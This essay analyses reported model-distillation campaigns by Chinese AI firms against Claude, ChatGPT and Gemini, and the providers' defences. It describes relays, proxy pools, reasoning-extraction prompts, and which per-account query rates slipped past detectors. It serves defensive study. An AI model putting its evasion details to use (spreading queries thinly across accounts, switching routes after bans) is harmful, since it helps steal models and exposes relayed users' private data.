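Xiaomi also used real people's requests, saving its customers' conversations with its MiMo models and later sending them to Claude in more than 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts. Most of this traffic began near the end of a free trial of MiMo, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to collect conversations. Stored requests need not follow the daily pattern of the people who wrote them, so a provider could detect them by their timing even if their wording looks ordinary.

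SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges with Claude. A buyer of transcripts doesn't send the queries itself, so a provider cannot stop the buyer by limiting or banning its accounts and has to find the intermediary instead.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own intermediary through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax built the service to collect exchanges with those models. That is plausible, though the evidence is indirect.

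Relays can also hide many people behind one account. In a separate investigation of biological research, Anthropic traced an account to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A detector that compared this account's queries with each other would have been comparing queries from unrelated people.

### Reports from OpenAI, Google and US agencies

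In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, OpenAI described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators used the service as customers do, but in ways that violated its terms. OpenAI stresses that they did not break its encryption or get into stored conversations.

The distillation campaign against OpenAI started small in early July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts with the same extraction pattern from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but does not know whether all of the activity was connected.

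Google reported in February that a single campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model. It blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* doesn't give the number of accounts used, so it is unclear whether a per-account limit would have helped.

In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They describe attackers who spread their requests across model developers, cloud companies and aggregators, which offer many companies' models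 through one interface and obscure who is sending the requests. If a provider blocks one route, the attackers' software automatically switches to another. Some companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

### From two queries a day to 860

The reports give enough figures to estimate how busy the accounts were in five cases.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
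|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | one day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 860 |
| Zhipu's collection of reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot's relay | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 2 days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

These are averages, and some accounts were probably much busier than others. The daily rates also assume that every account was open for the whole period. If Moonshot's accounts were open for only two days each, each account would have sent about 28 requests a day, but still only 56 in total.

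A limit of 100 queries per account per day, as in the earlier example, would have stopped most of Alibaba's traffic. To keep up its peak volume, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. Phone verification for the extra 26,500, at the average US price of $0.26 each, would have cost about $7,000. Zhipu would have needed about 770 accounts instead of 273. The limit would not have affected the other three campaigns.

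Such a limit would also inconvenience honest customers. A programming agent may send a separate request for each step of a task, so one developer could easily send more than 100 a day. An Alibaba account could have sent its average number of daily queries in half a minute under a limit as loose as the 1,800 queries a minute that Google once allowed.

PRADA and VarDetect were built for images, but their minimum sample of about 100 queries can be used to estimate which campaigns would have given a per-account detector enough data. An average Alibaba account would have sent that many in about three hours, a Zhipu account in less than nine, and a Xiaomi account in about a week. Moonshot's average account didn't reach 100 during the ten days, and the accounts in the campaign against OpenAI had sent only four queries each. D-ADD's shortest window, 16 queries, would have filled on the third day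 of Moonshot's relay, but with requests from real customers.

Defences might therefore have worked against Alibaba and Zhipu if they relied on the more careful version of the single-client assumption, which allows an attacker many accounts but expects each to be detectable. The same defences would have failed against Moonshot, whose relay accounts each sent about 39 requests a week. That rate is close to the 33 in Khilar's simulations, where tests of individual accounts caught at most 1% of campaigns.

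### Different counts for the same company

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to US senators. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory used 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* (Kanchwala) gives the number of exchanges as 28.8 million, less than a fifth of the total Anthropic published three months later.

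| Company | Published | Period covered | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | June 2026 | April to June | 28.8 million | nearly 25,000 |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | not stated | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in the ten-day relay |
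| DeepSeek | February 2026 | not stated | over 150,000 | not stated |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not stated |

Alibaba's two periods overlap, so adding the counts could count some exchanges twice. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter fell in May and June, another 122 million would remain. At the peak rate of nearly 3 million a day, those would take about 41 days. Either the campaign ran close to its peak for weeks after the letter's count ended, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

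The account numbers also measure different things. The 25,000 accounts in the letter are all those used over a period of up to three months, including any that Anthropic banned during that time, while the 3,500 are those active on the busiest days. The accounts in the letter averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over the whole period.

DeepSeek's September total was about 80 times its February total. Some of the increase is probably real growth, but Anthropic also learned to recognise more of the traffic, and the later total may include customers' requests that DeepSeek forwarded. Moonshot's average number of exchanges per account fell from at least 3,400 in February, when fewer than a thousand accounts had made 3.4 million exchanges, to 56 in the relay. Making fewer exchanges per account would help an attacker avoid per-account limits, but the reports do not show that this was Moonshot's reason.

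### How the companies linked the accounts

Anthropic had to show that the accounts belonged together and then work out who was behind them. In DeepSeek's case, accounts shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic thinks this was load balancing, in which software distributes work among accounts. Khilar's timing method is meant to detect this kind of coordination. Anthropic then used metadata, the technical details sent with each request, to trace the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

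Moonshot was harder to detect because it used several kinds of account. Anthropic identified it from metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It identified MiniMax from metadata and infrastructure, and checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's published product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so a sudden switch is useful mainly as support for other evidence.

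The wording of the requests also helped Anthropic identify the campaigns. It saw variations of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of accounts. One such prompt is unremarkable, and a detector that kept a separate history for each account would have missed most of the repetition. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services and confirmed Anthropic's findings.

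Most of this evidence came from outside the query text, which was all that Khilar's main detectors could use. This evidence depends on attackers reusing something, which they can pay to avoid. Alibaba's virtual cards and household connections made payment and network data less useful, at some extra cost per account.

Alibaba's move to a second pool resembles the active test that Khilar proposed, in which a provider restricts one group of accounts and checks whether traffic rises elsewhere. Anthropic did not choose the date of its ban at random, so it could not use Khilar's method to calculate the odds of a coincidence. But a sudden move of such a large volume would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

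Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Linking the accounts had therefore led to a proxy service with several clients, and Anthropic needed further evidence to decide which client had sent which requests. Linked accounts can also be used for large, coordinated fraud that does not involve copying a model. Anthropic found a Chinese studio that used the same kind of reseller to run more than 20 dating apps, whose artificial personalities sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

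### Bans on whole networks and checks on identity

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can ban them together. OpenAI also bans whole networks, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese article about an OpenAI report published in November. The article says the bans can reach thousands or tens of thousands of accounts a week.

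Banning a whole network of accounts at once removes the attacker's reserve accounts and makes all the accounts' histories useless. In the earlier cost formula, this is a very high ban rate, and the attacker has to buy a new set of accounts. The ban still won't stop the attacker if a proxy service can supply that set within hours or has a second pool ready, as Alibaba did.

Identity checks are meant to make it harder to replace banned accounts. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters were using those routes most often. By September, it could also demand proof of identity from accounts that showed signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and ban those that failed to provide it. Most customers avoid this later check, but so do distillers whose accounts raise no suspicion.

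OpenAI has also limited how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). New rules that took effect on 20 November require intermediaries to get approval before offering access to OpenAI's models. A device limit makes each account more expensive for an attacker, who has to buy or convincingly fake more devices, but it can also affect families and small offices that share a computer.

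The three US agencies recommend watching for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and volumes typical of a large company. A provider can check for all of these one account at a time. Such checks would work against Alibaba's campaign, at 860 exchanges per account a day, but probably not against Moonshot's, at six. The agencies also advise companies to compare activity across model developers, cloud services and aggregators, which is more likely to expose a distributed campaign.

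AI companies already share some information about attacks. Anthropic passes technical details to other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. OpenAI shared information about the July campaign with groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability. If one company can tell the others which payment details or network addresses a proxy service uses, an attacker gains less by switching companies. However, the companies would have to exchange customer data, and one company's mistaken suspicion could spread to the others.

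### Hiding the reasoning and altering the answers

A provider can also make each account's answers less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic encrypts the original reasoning and restricts what new API accounts can do with conversations that contain it. Hiding reasoning works the same way for every account, so it does not rely on the single-client assumption. OpenAI fixed the flaw that the July campaign had exploited, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring.

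OpenAI tested how much access to a model's full reasoning helps in copying it. According to 新智元, researchers trained versions of the same student model on either a stronger model's full reasoning or the summaries and final answers that users can see. The versions trained on the full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

In another internal test, six AI models tried to get OpenAI's systems to reveal their reasoning. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that the average success rate fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. If each request had a 0.2% chance of success, Alibaba's peak volume of 3 million requests a day would produce about 6,000 successes, compared with 1.6 million at the old rate.

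Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who finds a method that works will repeat it. Failed attempts also give the provider evidence, and 499 failures from one account would be much more conspicuous than one failure from each of 499 accounts.

The US agencies go further and advise providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make answers less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. The agencies warn that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation probably has no such checks and may act on an altered answer without noticing. With a relay, the altered answers would also reach people who had asked Kimi or DeepSeek a question.

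### What the 90 to 99% reduction measures

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's more precise claim that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", which is equivalent to a 90 to 99% reduction. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process.

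The figure therefore measures how much hidden reasoning distillers obtained, not the number of attacks, accounts or ordinary answers. A distiller who got no reasoning could still collect as many final answers as before, and Moonshot's relay would continue to supply them. The figure also does not show how much worse the copies became.

Anthropic can count only the reasoning taken by distillers it recognises. If some moved to accounts it had not linked to them, the measured amount would fall even though they were still collecting data. The safeguards probably explain much of such a large drop, since they restrict access to reasoning directly. But a before-and-after comparison of known attackers cannot separate the two effects.

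The remaining amount could still be substantial. If the reasoning harvested at Alibaba's peak was proportional to its 3 million exchanges a day, a reduction of 90 to 99% would leave the equivalent of 30,000 to 300,000 exchanges a day. Khilar's small student model improved considerably with only 10,000 answers. A leading laboratory would need far more to improve a modern model, so the comparison shows only that a large percentage reduction does not necessarily leave a small amount.

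### Costs to legitimate users

On 8 November 2026, many ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports that some were paying $200 a month and that some had received no warning. Users who lose an account can lose saved conversations and unfinished client work.

机器之心 collected reports from users and found that many of the closed accounts belonged to people who had shared subscriptions, resold free API credit or turned a subscription into an unofficial API. Student accounts and accounts registered in countries with lower prices were also common. Some users said they had done none of this, including one who used the free version only to read academic papers. These reports come from the users themselves, and resellers have a reason to claim innocence.

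OpenAI had not explained the closures when 机器之心 published its article, so the link to distillation was a guess. In an earlier case, OpenAI mistakenly closed a security researcher's account for suspected cyber abuse, then apologised and restored it 11 days later.

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a false-alarm rate from these complaints. If the company closed 20,000 accounts in a week and 2% were mistakes, 400 legitimate users would lose access. Banning linked accounts together can make a mistake affect more users, because one wrong link may connect a whole university or company to an attacker.

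The attackers harm other people too. Proxy services use stolen cards and API keys, whose owners may have to pay for the queries. The relays also exposed their users' data. Xiaomi's requests contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of its users, in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic's report describes individual conversations that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded, including one in which a user analysed camera footage of a single person's movements. Anthropic's investigators, or their software, must have examined the content of these conversations as well as their metadata. Better account linkage can therefore mean less privacy for people who never chose to use the provider's service.

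### Disputed evidence and unseen campaigns

Neither of Anthropic's two main reports includes a reply from the companies it accuses. Johnson, writing for the news site CyberScoop, says that OpenAI published no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot and declined to give more details "for security reasons". CyberScoop had asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no response. Withholding evidence can be sensible, because an attacker who knew how OpenAI had linked the accounts could avoid the same mistake, but readers then have to take the attribution on trust.

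Some details in the US agencies' account are inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek used several American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had been released early that year. The agencies may have combined several periods, or meant later versions of V3. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so using it doesn't require fake accounts.

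The agencies also write that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic says Moonshot's relay mainly used Opus models and mentions Fable only in connection with Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may have had intelligence that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish. These differences do not disprove the broader accusation, which Anthropic supports with much more specific evidence, but they are a reason not to treat the two accounts as interchangeable.

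In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) questions how much distillation contributes to the threat and wants policymakers to find out before they impose new restrictions. The number of exchanges does not measure that contribution. A large number of stolen answers may have improved a Chinese model only slightly if the company already had good training data, or a great deal if the model lacked a particular skill. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but gives no figures.

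The companies reporting these campaigns also have an interest in how governments respond. Anthropic uses its February findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, and 新智元 reports that OpenAI has asked the US Congress for legislation. The Decoder introduced Google's and OpenAI's complaints about data theft with "yes, you read that right", apparently mocking how AI companies gathered their own training data. A commercial or political motive can affect which campaigns a company publishes and how it describes them, even if its counts are accurate.

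A larger problem is that companies can report only what they detect. Suppose there were 10 campaigns with busy accounts and 100 with quiet ones, and providers detected 90% of the first group and 5% of the second. On average, they would report nine busy campaigns and five quiet ones. Readers would conclude that most campaigns used busy accounts, although 100 of the 110 did not. The quiet campaigns reported would mostly be those whose operators had made some other mistake, such as reusing a payment card.

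The same bias may affect which countries appear in the reports. A Chinese company has to evade Anthropic's regional restrictions to query Claude, and the fake identities and proxy services it uses are among the signs Anthropic looks for. A company in the United States or Europe could open accounts in the names of real employees and pay with valid cards. If it copied Claude slowly through those accounts, it would leave much less of the evidence used in the published cases.
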